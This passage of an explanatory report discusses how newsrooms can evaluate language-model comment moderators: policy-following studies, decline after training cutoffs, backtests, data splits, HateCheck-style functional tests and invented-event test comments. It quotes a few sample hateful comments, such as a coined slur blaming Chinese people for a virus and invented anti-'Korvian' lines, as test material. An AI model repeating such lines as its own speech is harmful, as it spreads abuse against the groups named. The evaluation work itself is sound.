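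This could also help with new words. Suppose a model's training text ended in 2019 and it is given the comment "The bateaters gave us this virus, deport the Chinese". It might flag the comment even though the insult wasn't in its training text, because the rest of the sentence is hostile enough. It would probably pass "A bateater has moved in next door". Once someone notices the new word, an editor could fix that by adding a line to the prompt explaining what it means, which takes a minute and no labelled examples.

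*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that this ease is partly an illusion, since people still have to write, test and try out each new prompt. Recent models can at least make good use of detailed rules. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, collected posts from the social network Bluesky between March and December 2025 and labelled 4,000 of them by hand. They then gave several models Bluesky's rules, about 3,000 words in all. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the models compared with Bluesky's own moderation as follows:

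| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

When the models were given only a short description of each kind of violation, they flagged far too many posts. Detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. Llama Guard, which Meta trained to recognise a fixed list of harms, had an F1 of only 0.14, while the general model it was built from reached 0.44. Giving Llama Guard the full rules didn't close the gap. Training a model specifically for moderation can therefore make it inflexible, like an ordinary classifier.

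Only 2.7% of the random posts broke the rules, so each recall figure depends on about 27 posts and could easily be off by 15 points or more. Many of Bluesky's categories concern sexual or violent images, which have little to do with newspaper comments. Majumdar and colleagues don't report results by month or compare posts from before and after each model's training text ended. Their study is good evidence that current models can apply a written policy, but it wasn't designed to test whether they stay accurate when new events occur.

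### Does the model follow a new rule?

A model may keep applying its default standard for abuse even when the prompt gives a different one. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (*Alignment Inertia*, 2026) tested this with 500 tweets and two older, fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They first asked each model, without giving it any rules, whether to remove or allow each tweet. Then they gave it either a more permissive policy or a stricter one and counted how many decisions changed.

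Under the permissive policy, Llama reversed 51% of its earlier removals and Mistral reversed 73%. Under the strict policy, Llama reversed 48% of its earlier decisions to allow a tweet and Mistral reversed 58%. Barreto and colleagues count every unchanged decision as a failure to follow the new policy.

That is too harsh, because the two groups of supposedly conflicting cases add up to all 500 tweets, including 150 that the original annotators had found neither hateful nor offensive. A model that allows one of those 150 under the strict policy is applying the policy correctly. The clearest example is a version of Llama that Barreto and colleagues trained further on the strict policy. It removed 75% of the hateful tweets and 79% of the offensive ones that it had previously allowed, and left up about 95% of the harmless ones. An editor would probably be pleased with that, but it counts as a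 success rate of only 21%. Some of the resistance may be real, since the models without this further training were often very confident in the decisions they kept, but an editor can't tell how much from the percentages.

Explaining a word's different meanings in the prompt has mixed results too. Chance and Chang (2026) tested this in *Policy Over Purpose* with 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as friendly or proud terms. Members of those groups had judged how each post used the word. Adding definitions to the prompt brought four systems closer to these judgements and moved two further away.

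Google's ShieldGemma recognised reclaimed uses much better once its rules explicitly allowed them, with F1 rising from 0.45 to 0.64. But it also rated derogatory uses as less likely to break the rules, which made it more likely to miss real abuse. Most of the models in Chance and Chang's study date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

Instead of explaining a rule, a newsroom can show the model similar comments that moderators have already judged. Majumdar and colleagues found that examples worked about as well as detailed rules for Gemini 3.5, with an F1 of 0.59 compared with 0.60, but cost roughly three times as much. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models that read instructions but return only a choice or a score. Past decisions generally made one of them, Jev, more accurate. They often changed how many posts the other,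 Laya, flagged without making it better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. *Case as Judge* (2026) handles a change of policy by editing a library of past cases, without changing the model or the prompt. All these methods need moderators to have judged some comments on the new subject, so they can't help with the first comments on a breaking story.

### Words and events after the cutoff

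A model may have encountered a new insult in ordinary web text before its knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends, even if no moderator ever labelled an example. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) warns that researchers overestimate a model's ability to generalise when they treat every expression missing from its labelled examples as new to it. For an insult coined after the cutoff, the model has only the comment and whatever else the prompt contains. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) proposes letting the model search for unfamiliar Chinese terms. That could work for slang that people have already explained online, but probably not for an insult coined an hour ago.

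A proper test would therefore compare comments from before and after a model's cutoff, but most studies don't do this. For example, the untrained language model that Jin and colleagues ran on tweets about the cooking show was years newer than the tweets. The largest study of language models and changing hate speech, by Di Bonaventura and colleagues, has much the same limitation. All the cutoffs it lists are from September 2021 or later, while its Reddit posts date from 2017 to 2022 and its new words from 2020 to 2023.

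The study's language models received only a one-line request to label each text "respectful" or "toxic", with no definition of either term. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a model could do if the prompt included a newspaper's rules.

In the test that replaced a familiar word with a new one, a low rate of changed labels isn't necessarily good. OpenAI's Moderation API never changed its label because it gave every sentence the same one. GPT-4o changed its label for 9.4% of the pairs, compared with 3.5% to 6.5% for four smaller models trained specifically to detect hate speech, although its macro-F1 was higher than theirs.

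GPT-3.5-turbo has the earliest listed cutoff, September 2021, so words that appeared in 2022 should have been new to it. It changed its label for 12.4% of the pairs with words from 2020, 21.8% for 2021 and 12.4% for 2022. There is no sign of a jump after the cutoff. But the test had roughly 100 pairs a year and mostly non-abusive words, so it could easily have missed a problem with new slurs.

### GPT-4o's apparent decline

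GPT-4o's F1 on hate fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022, mostly because the share of hateful Reddit posts fell. Its error rates for each year can show whether it also got worse at recognising hate. Di Bonaventura and colleagues don't report those rates, but readers can calculate them from the published scores.

The first step is to find the hateful share from the scores of FLAN-T5-small, the model that apparently labelled every post harmless. Its recall on harmless posts is 1 and its precision is their share of the sample, c, so its F1 on them is

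$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{1+c}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{F_1}{2-F_1}$$

That F1 was 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022, which gives harmless shares of 0.671/1.329 = 50% and 0.828/1.172 = 71%.

GPT-4o's error rates follow from its two F1 scores, F_h on hateful and F_n on harmless posts. If π is the hateful share, m the share of posts that the model flags, r its recall on hate and f its false positive rate, then

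$$m = \frac{1-F_n}{1-\frac{1}{2}(F_h+F_n)} - \pi, \qquad r = \frac{F_h(\pi+m)}{2\pi}, \qquad f = \frac{m-\pi r}{1-\pi}$$

For 2017, with F_h at 0.762 and F_n at 0.737, this gives a recall of 81% and a false positive rate of 31%. Now apply these rates to 1,000 posts from 2022, of which 294 are hateful and 706 harmless. GPT-4o would catch 237 hateful posts and flag 217 harmless ones, for an F1 of

$$\frac{2 \times 237}{294 + 237 + 217} = 0.63$$

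The actual figure was 0.60. The smaller share of hateful posts thus accounts for about 0.13 of the 0.16 drop. Repeating the calculation for every year gives:

| Year | Hateful share | F1 on hate | Hate caught | Harmless posts flagged | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50% | 0.76 | 81% | 31% | 75% |
| 2018 | 38% | 0.71 | 88% | 36% | 76% |
| 2019 | 33% | 0.67 | 87% | 36% | 76% |
| 2020 | 32% | 0.64 | 81% | 34% | 74% |
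| 2021 | 30% | 0.63 | 85% | 37% | 74% |
| 2022 | 29% | 0.60 | 81% | 36% | 72% |

GPT-4o caught the same share of the hate in 2022 as in 2017, but it should have caught less if it had increasingly failed to understand new insults. The rest of the drop comes from more false alarms, and that increase may be due to chance. The 2017 sample appears to have had only 120 posts, judging by how the published scores round, which gives the 31% a margin of error of about 12 points.

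The calculation assumes that FLAN-T5-small called every post harmless. Di Bonaventura and colleagues also left out answers that didn't follow the instructions, so FLAN-T5-small's sample may differ slightly from GPT-4o's. Neither problem is likely to matter much, because the Moderation API flagged hardly anything and its results give nearly the same shares. The prediction of 0.63 also assumes that GPT-4o's error rates stayed constant, and judging by the table, they roughly did.

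But GPT-4o's training text ran to October 2023, so none of this language was newer than the model. GPT-3.5-turbo is again a better test, because its training text ended before any of the 2022 posts were written. Its average recall, calculated the same way, was 63% in 2020, 66% in 2021 and 63% in 2022. That is mildly reassuring, though nothing on Reddit in 2022 was comparable to the start of the pandemic.

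### Can ordinary benchmarks identify the best model?

A newsroom choosing between models may look at their scores on published benchmarks, which are fixed collections of labelled texts. Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that these scores do not reliably predict performance on changing language. They ranked the 20 models on four benchmarks and on their two tests, then calculated Spearman's correlation between each benchmark ranking and each test ranking. The eight coefficients range from −0.31 to 0.19.

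All the 90% confidence intervals include zero. With 20 models, the results are compatible with no relationship or a moderate one in either direction, so they don't show that models with good benchmark scores do worse on changing language.

The coefficients also don't match the scores in the same paper. For HateCheck, a benchmark of short test sentences, the published correlation with the Reddit results is −0.27, but ranking the models by their published scores gives +0.70. Across the four benchmarks, the recalculated correlations are between 0.66 and 0.75 for the Reddit posts, and between 0.57 and 0.68 for macro-F1 on the sentences with new words. The researchers probably miscalculated the coefficients.

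Part of this strong agreement comes from models that do badly on everything, and the benchmarks are less helpful for ranking the best models. The top three models on HateCheck are versions of RoBERTa trained on posts that people wrote to fool a classifier. On the Reddit posts they come ninth, tenth and eleventh, while GPT-4o, fifth on HateCheck, comes first. A newsroom could use benchmarks to rule out weak models, but it should compare the rest on its own recent comments.

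Cost may also limit a site's choice, since Perspective was free. Running Gemini 3.5 with the full rules on Majumdar and colleagues' 4,000 posts cost up to $49. At that price, a site with 10,000 comments a day would pay about $120 a day, though comments without images should cost less. Smaller models are an alternative. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) released one that takes written rules and runs on a single consumer graphics card. They report that it matches or beats much larger models in their own evaluation.

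A newsroom will need a new threshold whichever system it chooses. Perspective's scores don't give the probability that a live comment is abusive, because Jigsaw scaled them on a collection that was half toxic, and a score of 0.5 from a language model may mean something different. Until Perspective closes on 31 December, the newsroom can run both systems on the same comments and have moderators label a sample to set the new threshold. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets, but a newspaper that wants scores for its own comments will have to collect them before the closure.

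## How can past comments be used to estimate future performance?

A newspaper choosing a new classifier can use a backtest to estimate how each candidate would have performed if it had gone live a year or two earlier. Each model may use only what the newsroom had on the simulated launch date, and it is scored on comments that readers wrote afterwards.

### Running a backtest

Suppose the simulated launch date is 1 April. The training data has to end earlier, because labels take time to become final. A moderator who approves comments before publication decides within hours, but readers' reports, appeals and outside annotators can add weeks. If nearly all labels are final after a month, the training data should end on 1 March. Some comments from March will already have labels by April, but leaving them out is safer. At a site where moderators mostly check what readers report, the early labels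 would be mainly deletions, so March would look far more abusive than it was.

The newsroom then trains the model, sets the threshold using the same data, and scores the model on each later quarter. It moves the launch date forward by three months and repeats the procedure until it reaches the end of the archive. The results form a matrix with a row for each launch date and a column for each test period. The monthly scores of the German newspaper's older model are one row of such a matrix.

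The numbers in the following example are invented. They show average recall, in per cent, at a newspaper where a huge story breaks at the start of the fourth quarter. Each model trains on 20,000 comments, and all models in a column are tested on the same comments.

| Model launched at the start of | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 76 | 75 | 74 | 66 | 67 |
| Q2 | | 76 | 75 | 67 | 68 |
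| Q3 | | | 76 | 68 | 69 |
| Q4 | | | | 69 | 70 |
| Q5 | | | | | 75 |
| Comparison model | 77 | 77 | 77 | 74 | 76 |

The first row shows the results if the newspaper never retrains the classifier. Average recall is lowest in the fourth quarter, ten points below the first. The row's average of 71.6 shows little of this drop.

The effect of a model's age is clearer down the columns than along the rows, where it is mixed with the effect of the story. In the third quarter, the three models score 74, 75 and 76, so each extra quarter of age lowers the score by one point. The columns also show that launching a new model every quarter, instead of keeping the first one, raises the score by one point in the second quarter, two in the third and three in the fourth. The gain from retraining is eight points in the fifth quarter because the newest model is the first trained on comments about the story.

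### Separating age from other causes

The comparison model in the last row trains on 20,000 comments from the test quarter, none of which are in the test set. No newsroom could deploy such a model, but its score measures how hard each quarter's comments are for a model with up-to-date training data. It loses three points in the fourth quarter, so three of the first model's ten lost points come from harder comments. Another three come from the first model's age, since it scores 66 and the newest model scores 69. The remaining four come from a story that no deployed model had trained on.

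Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, make the same correction. They trained small language models on web pages from single years and measured how badly each one predicted text from every other year. If L(s,t) is the loss in year t of a model trained on year s, the excess loss is

$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t)$$

The excess loss grew with the gap between the training and test years, and it was larger when the training year came first. Because the excess loss subtracts L(t,t), a single difficult test period, like the pandemic block in Justen and colleagues' experiment, can't produce this asymmetry by itself. A newsroom that tests a new model on old comments will therefore probably underestimate its future losses.

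Equal training sizes matter because otherwise a later model usually has more data as well as newer data. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) built matrices in which each model trained on all the data available up to its cutoff. This is realistic, and a newsroom that plans to train this way should run this version too, but it can't separate the effect of newer data from the effect of more data.

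*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) includes an experiment with training sets of about equal size. Three models learned to write headlines for news articles, each from about half of an archive from 1994 to 2003, and were tested on articles from 2004. The model trained on the older half scored 0.161 on ROUGE-2, which measures how many word pairs a headline shares with the real one. The model trained on the newer half scored 0.208, and one trained on a random half scored 0.205, so mixing in old articles did almost no harm as long as there were new ones too. Part of the older model's loss was trivial, because it wrote "U.S." when newspapers had increasingly switched to "US".

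Estimates from past comments also need to control for changes in the share of hateful comments. Stepanova and Ross (2023), in *Temporal Generalizability in Multimodal Misinformation Detection*, trained a model to tell true from false Reddit posts and tested it on five successive periods of about five months each. Accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.40, but the share of false posts also fell, from 76% to 31%. When they gave every test period the same mix of true and false posts, accuracy fell only from 0.60 to 0.42. Even the original 0.82 was only slightly better than the 0.76 a program would have scored in the first period by calling every post false.

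A backtest should report recall, the false positive rate and the base rate for each period, so that an editor can calculate the precision to expect at any other base rate.

### Which past score is the best forecast?

Thomas and colleagues also asked how to predict a model's next score from its earlier ones. They ran 19 open-weight language models on 12 dated collections, with tasks such as classifying patents and answering biomedical questions. Compared with using the usual benchmark score, an average over all dates, using only the latest year's score cut the average prediction error by about a third. Using only the latest month's score cut it by about a fifth, and standard forecasting methods improved the monthly predictions further.

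None of these collections contain reader comments, and no forecast of this kind can anticipate a shock. In the invented matrix, the newest model scored 76 in each of the first three quarters, so the natural forecast for the fourth was 76, but it scored 69. The latest score is a sensible forecast for an ordinary quarter. The worst quarter in the archive is a better guide to how far a big story might lower the score, though it is only one example if the archive covers only one such story.

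Recent scores helped less consistently with choosing between models. The latest month's score was no better than the overall average at predicting which model would do best the next month. Thomas and colleagues explain that much of the change over time affected all the models alike, so it didn't change their ranking.

An editor wants the model that scores highest after launch, even if its score drops more than those of other models. Holzinger and Colletti advise against choosing a model only by its score on data from the training period, because the models that did best there often lost the most later. When models had to tell boys from girls in American school yearbook photographs, the best networks lost about 14 points on later years and the smallest, simplest one lost seven. But the best networks still got about 79% of the later photographs right, compared with 62% for the simple one. The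 rankings did change when the gap between training and testing became very long, so the most important scores are those at the age when the newsroom expects to replace the model.

### Wild-Time

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, turned tests of this kind into a public benchmark. Its five datasets contain yearbook portraits, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and the titles of research papers. The first of its two protocols, Eval-Fix, uses a single split date. If R_t is the score in test period t and there are n test periods, then

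$$\text{Avg} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} R_t, \qquad \text{Worst} = \min_{t} R_t$$

For the first row of the invented matrix, these are 71.6 and 66. The second protocol, Eval-Stream, uses many training dates but tests each model only on the next K periods. With T models, and R_{i,j} as the score in period j of a model trained up to period i,

$$\text{Avg}_{\text{stream}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{i}\sum_{j=i+1}^{i+K} R_{i,j}, \qquad \text{Worst}_{\text{stream}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}\min_{i<j\le i+K} R_{i,j}$$

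The first four models in the example, each tested on two quarters, have an average score of 73.1. Their "worst" score, 71.8, is the average of each model's lower score, and the lowest of the eight scores is 68. A newsroom that wants to know how badly a detector can perform should look for the lowest number in the matrix.

In their abstract, Yao and colleagues report an average performance drop of 20% between the training years and later years. Their main table implies a smaller drop of about 11.5 points, or 15% of the original scores. Even that overstates ordinary decline, because they only accepted datasets with a substantial drop and chose the split date that made each drop largest. They left out a weather dataset that showed almost no loss, and a drug dataset because its drop was sudden and they wanted gradual change. These choices are reasonable for comparing methods, but they make the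 benchmark a poor guide to how much a newspaper's detector will decline, especially in a pandemic.

The headline task is the closest to comment moderation. A small version of BERT sorts HuffPost headlines into 11 categories, such as crime, sports and travel. After training on headlines from 2012 to 2015, it correctly classified 79.4% of other headlines from those years and 70.4% of headlines from 2016 to 2018. A model trained on headlines from all seven years correctly classified 78.1% of the later ones, so most of the nine-point drop came from the lack of recent training data rather than from the later headlines being harder. Yao and colleagues don't say whether the two training sets were the same size.

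They write that this check showed a large gap on every task. But when predicting which patients would return to hospital, the model trained on all years did worse than the one trained only on the early years (57.2% against 61.3%), so outdated training data can't easily explain the gap on that task.

Yao and colleagues compared 13 training methods, including ordinary training. Some train the model to rely on patterns that hold in every period, and others keep updating it as newer data arrive. None was consistently better than ordinary training. On the headlines, the 11 methods suitable for text scored between 69.4% and 71.2%, so the best one recovered less than one percentage point of the nine-point loss.

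More recent results give a newsroom little reason to expect an easy solution. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) examined methods that estimate a future model's parameters from those of past models, and found that none did better across several datasets than simply using the most recent model. *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (2025) still uses the headline task, with the same training and test years. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear improvement over the strongest existing methods, with accuracy rising from 0.688 to 0.744. But the tests used 18 small tables of data, eight of them artificial, and the method isn't designed for free text.

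Training on newer data is a more dependable remedy, even when labels are scarce. Thomas and colleagues simulated a fixed budget for labelling software security flaws by cause. Using the whole budget on flaws from the most recent year, rather than spreading it over all earlier years, raised accuracy in the following year by an average of 2.6 points.

### The argument over random splits

Not everyone agrees that researchers should split their data by time. Many language datasets come with a standard split, often based on the order in which the texts appeared. In 2019, Kyle Gorman and Steven Bedrick showed that a standard split can rank competing systems differently from random splits. They recommended random splits because they worried that researchers would judge one system better based on a single arbitrary test set.

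Søgaard and colleagues replied that random splits make systems look better than they are. For seven language tasks, they compared scores on a random split with scores on a new sample from a similar source, and the random split was too optimistic on all seven. In one task, a model sorted news headlines into five genres. It avoided 68% of the errors that guessing would produce on a random split, but 62% on the following year's headlines. If guessing had the same error rate on both, the model made about a fifth more errors on the new headlines. Standard splits were also too optimistic on all five tasks that had one, so splitting the texts once, in order, doesn't guarantee a realistic estimate.

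These gaps don't measure the effect of time alone. The largest was for detecting swapped words in sentences, where the proportion of avoided errors fell from 81% to 45%, but the new sample for that task came from a different collection of books. Only three of the seven tasks used later texts from the same source as their new sample, and their gaps were much smaller.

Søgaard and colleagues also tried difficult splits, making the test texts differ as much as possible from the training texts. The resulting estimates were still too optimistic on four tasks and were too pessimistic on the other three. A difficult split can reveal weaknesses, but it doesn't predict the next quarter's score. They would prefer several independent test sets, which the columns of a backtest roughly provide.

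In 2020, Gorman and Piotr Szymański gave a reasonable defence of random splits, writing that their estimates hold as long as the datasets are a representative sample of a coherent population. Under that condition, repeated random splits are a good way to test whether one system beats another by more than luck. Søgaard and colleagues think the condition rarely holds, and it certainly fails for a comment archive that ends before a major event.

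Testing on random splits can even lead to choosing the wrong system. When Søgaard and colleagues removed one component from a program that labels parts of speech, its score fell from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but rose from 0.927 to 0.930 on the new sample. A newsroom should therefore choose between systems by testing them on later comments. It will still need a random split within each quarter to build the comparison model.

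### How later information gets in

A backtest overestimates future performance if the model benefits from information the newsroom couldn't have had on the launch date. This can happen if someone chooses the vocabulary from the whole archive while preparing the data, as Justen and colleagues may have done. It also happens when an engineer tries ten models on the test quarters and reports the best one's score, because some of its lead is probably luck. Holding back the last quarter until the model is chosen gives a fairer estimate.

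Copied comments can also distort estimates of future performance. Suppose a campaign posts the same paragraph 200 times before the launch date and 100 times after it. A live classifier would have seen the first 200 copies too, so it is fair to count the later ones as successes if the model catches them. But those successes are weak evidence of how well it handles new texts. Counting each text only once gives a better estimate of that. Copies can also inflate the comparison model's score, because its training and test comments come from the same weeks. The deployed models would then seem to have lost more performance than they had.

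Archives often store only the latest decision on each comment. If moderators approve a comment in March and delete it in June after complaints, a model launched in April would have been trained with that comment labelled acceptable. A backtest that takes its labels from today's archive would instead train the model with the comment labelled unacceptable. The effect is largest when moderators review old comments after a rule change, because the model then learns a rule that didn't exist at launch. A newsroom can avoid this by storing every decision with its date and training on the labels that applied at launch. It should use the final labels for the test comments, unless the rules have changed since.

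### Models that have read about the event

A pretrained language model can bring later information into a test on past comments, and the newsroom can't remove it. Suppose an editor takes a model released in 2026 and simulates a launch in February 2020, with a prompt that contains only the rules and examples available then. The model's training text probably includes years of writing about the pandemic. From this, the model may have learned who Christian Drosten is, which names for the virus were insults and what people said about masks. The training text may even include public comments from those months, or research datasets with their labels. Rejected comments that never appeared online are safer test material because the model can't have memorised them, but it would still have learned about the event from other text.

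Holzinger and Colletti suspect this kind of effect in their own results. They used text representations from RoBERTa to train models to sort research papers from 2000 to 2025 by subject. Most of the models lost only about three points on later papers, and Holzinger and Colletti attribute this small drop to RoBERTa having already learned the vocabulary. That is plausible for the earlier years, but RoBERTa dates from 2019, so its training data can't include terms that researchers coined after that. The task was also easy enough for most models to do well anyway.

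*AssayBench* (2026), a benchmark on the results of gene experiments, has a main split that uses experiments published before 2021 for training and those published after 2021 for testing. Because language models were probably trained on much of that literature, it adds a second test set of experiments published after September 2025. That set has only 19 experiments, which is too few for precise scores. The same principle applies to a newsroom, whose test comments have to be newer than both its labelled examples and the language model's training text.

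For a model whose training text ends in January 2026, this leaves less than a year of comments to test on. The editor could instead backtest a model from 2019 on comments from the start of the pandemic, but nobody would deploy that model today, and a newer one may perform better or worse on an unfamiliar event.

Old comments still have some use, because a model's knowledge of later events should mostly make its results look better. The models in Ushio and Camacho-Collados' hate speech test had this advantage and still lost 4.5 points, so a model without it would probably have lost at least as much. If a 2026 model does badly on comments from March 2020, that is a serious warning, while a good result is weak evidence that the model will cope with an event nobody has written about yet.

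## Can a model be tested on events that have not happened yet?

A newsroom has no comments on next year's events, so every test of how a classifier will handle them relies on a substitute. The simplest is to extend the trend in past scores, but that works only while change is gradual. Yao and colleagues included only gradual shifts in their Wild-Time benchmark because, they argued, models can extrapolate these better than sudden ones. They left out a dataset for predicting how strongly candidate drugs bind to their target molecules, where performance dropped abruptly in 2017. The correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.72 for a model trained on data from all years, but 0.36 for one whose training data ended in 2016. A curve fitted to a comment classifier's 2019 scores would have been just as useless for predicting its performance in March 2020.

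The alternatives are to hide a past event from the model or to invent an event.

### Leaving out an event, a group or a publisher

In *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) kept a real event out of the training data for a model that separates reliable from unreliable news. Their dataset, misinfo-general, contains 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, dated 2017 to 2022. For one test they removed every article containing a keyword related to COVID-19, trained on the rest and tested on the removed articles. In other tests they held back the smallest topics, the publishers with the fewest articles, or a whole class of publishers. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0 for guessing.

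| Held back from training | Score on familiar kinds of article | Score on held-back articles |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Least frequent publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Other "questionable" sources | 0.43 | 0.23 |

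The pandemic does not seem to have hurt the model's performance. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that established publishers wrote about it much as they had written about earlier events. The news articles in the model's pretraining text ended in February 2019, so it can't have learned about COVID-19 from those articles.

But this test was easier than a real deployment. Articles from 2021 that didn't contain the keywords stayed in the training data, so the model could still learn a good deal about the pandemic years. The same publishers also appeared in training and testing, and each article's label is its publisher's rating on the website Media Bias/Fact Check, so a model could get the label right from the publisher's style alone. Recognising publishers can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained to name the publisher scored only 0.18. Still, the labels are a rough guide to individual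 articles. When the researchers read 157 articles from a balanced mix of publishers, they judged only 30 likely or certain to be non-credible.

The paper also had no comparison model trained on pandemic articles, and such a model might have scored higher than 0.46. The paper's scores by year give some idea of how much higher. On articles from 2020, a model trained on 2019 articles scored 0.40, while one trained on 2020 articles scored 0.47. The equivalent gap was 0.01 or less for 2019, 2021 and 2022. The pandemic probably explains only part of the 2020 gap, because the 2020 model also beat the 2019 model by 0.03 on articles from 2019, and the publishers in the dataset changed from year to year.

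Unfamiliar publishers hurt performance far more than the unfamiliar event did, especially when those publishers came from one side of politics. When Verhoeven and colleagues kept only the most prolific publisher of each class in the training data, the loss on unfamiliar publishers grew from about 0.10 to 0.50, although the training set still held hundreds of thousands of articles.

A big story attracts people who have never commented before. A newsroom can simulate this by testing the detector only on accounts whose comments were all kept out of training. It can also hold back every comment that names a particular group, to test how the detector handles hostility towards a new target. Searching for the group's name will miss comments that only say "them", so the training data will still contain some hostility towards the group.

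### Splits based on a model's own representations

Someone has to think of a group or an event before it can be held back. Züfle and colleagues instead used a model's internal representations to choose which comments to hold back. They first trained a language model to detect hate speech. For each comment, they took the list of numbers the model computes just before its decision, in some versions compressed to as few as ten numbers. A clustering algorithm then grouped comments with similar numbers. They moved whole clusters into a test set, which had to contain 10% of the comments and the same share of hate speech as the training set.

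These two conditions prevent splits that are hard for trivial reasons, such as having hardly any hate speech in the training set. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022), which trains a program to find difficult splits, imposes similar conditions.

Züfle and colleagues chose the clusters in two ways. Subset-Sum-Split selects clusters whose totals add up to the required numbers. For example, if 240 of 1,000 comments are hateful, a test set of 100 needs 24 hateful comments and 76 clean ones. A cluster with 20 hateful and 10 clean comments and another with 4 and 66 would fit exactly, even if the two are otherwise unrelated. Closest-Split starts with the cluster farthest from all the others and adds its nearest neighbours until the test set is full, which removes one connected region from the training data.

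On Reddit comments, Subset-Sum-Split lowered F1 on hate considerably, but the size of the drop varied widely with the random starting point of the clustering. Closest-Split lowered F1 further and more consistently, mostly to below 25. Flagging every comment would have scored 38. On HateXplain, a collection of Twitter and Gab posts in three classes, Closest-Split lowered macro-F1 by about 36 points from a starting level between 60 and 66.

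On a separate random sample of HateXplain, models trained on the Closest-Split data did about as well as models trained on a random split, so the training data were good enough to learn from. A split built with one model was also nearly as hard for the other three.

The main weakness is that there is no reason to expect comments about a new event to fall in the region that the algorithm picks. In one HateXplain split that Züfle and colleagues plotted, the test posts lay between the normal posts and the hateful ones, where a classifier is likely to make errors anyway. A newsroom could still read the comments in the region where its classifier failed, which may reveal a kind of abuse that nobody had thought to test for.

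### Functional tests

A functional test checks one ability with short sentences written for the purpose. To decide which abilities to test in *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate and reviewed earlier research. Their 29 tests contain 3,728 sentences. Eighteen tests cover forms of hate, such as threats, slurs and altered spellings. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, as "I love immigrants" resembles "I hate immigrants". Most sentences come from templates with a gap for the group's name, so the researchers could test the same wording with the names of seven groups.

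Testing a model separately on different kinds of sentence can reveal faults that a single F1 score does not show. In December 2020, Perspective API correctly labelled 98.6% of sentences that openly dehumanised a group, but only 3.8% of harmless sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die" and 15.6% of those that quoted hate in order to condemn it. Readers are likely to write many comments of both harmless kinds after a terrorist attack. Perspective also recognised only 68% of hateful sentences with digits in place of letters.

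When a story breaks that could make a group a new target of hate, an editor can insert the group's name into HateCheck's templates and have results within minutes. For newspapers that don't publish in English, *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) offers similar tests in ten languages, with 27 tests for most of them.

Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that the model lacks one particular weakness. The sentences in HateCheck, their test suite, are fixed, so they can't test how a model handles changes in language, and each appears without an article or an earlier comment. A newspaper may also have to change some labels. HateCheck labels "Death to all capitalists" as non-hateful because capitalists aren't a protected group, though most newspapers would delete it.

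### Invented names and scenarios

Moderators can also write test comments about invented events. For example, they could make up a disease, Lormer fever, and a people, the Korvians, whom some readers blame for it. A hateful comment might be "The Korvians brought us Lormer fever, ship them all out", and a harmless one "The Korvians sent us doctors when Lormer fever broke out". Each comment should have a second version with familiar names, such as refugees and flu. If the classifier catches the familiar version of a hateful comment but misses the invented one, the new names caused the error. *Hatevolution* used the same kind of comparison for real new words.

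Invented names are particularly useful for testing large language models. When Verhoeven and colleagues gave articles to two models that write out their reasoning, the models often used information from their training about the publishers and people quoted. No model has been trained on text about the Korvians, an invented people. But the name alone doesn't show that they are a people rather than a football club or a rock band, so the test should include a headline that makes this clear.

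*Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* took a similar approach, using language models to write about 8,000 posts combining groups and expressions that were missing from a balanced training set. Some posts targeted groups that the original dataset didn't cover, such as Mongolians, Ukrainians or pregnant women. Two language models that had scored above 75 in micro-F1 on ordinary posts scored 46 to 47 on these, and 49 to 50 after training on a mixture of real and synthetic posts.

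Bad labels could explain more than half of the drop. An expert who checked 800 of the posts found that only 76% had the right label. Micro-F1 is the same as accuracy when each post has exactly one label, so if a model got 75% of these posts right and its errors were unrelated to the labeling errors, it would score only about 59% against the given labels.

A newsroom with a few hundred test comments can avoid this problem by having several people label each comment. Röttger and colleagues had five annotators label each sentence. They removed any sentence on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with all other sentences made from the same template.

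A test built from invented events is limited by what its writers can imagine, however carefully the comments are labelled. Moderators asked in 2019 to invent a disruptive news event would probably have chosen an attack or an election, because they had dealt with those before. They might have thought of an epidemic, but are unlikely to have predicted months of arguments about masks.

### Do difficult tests predict real losses?

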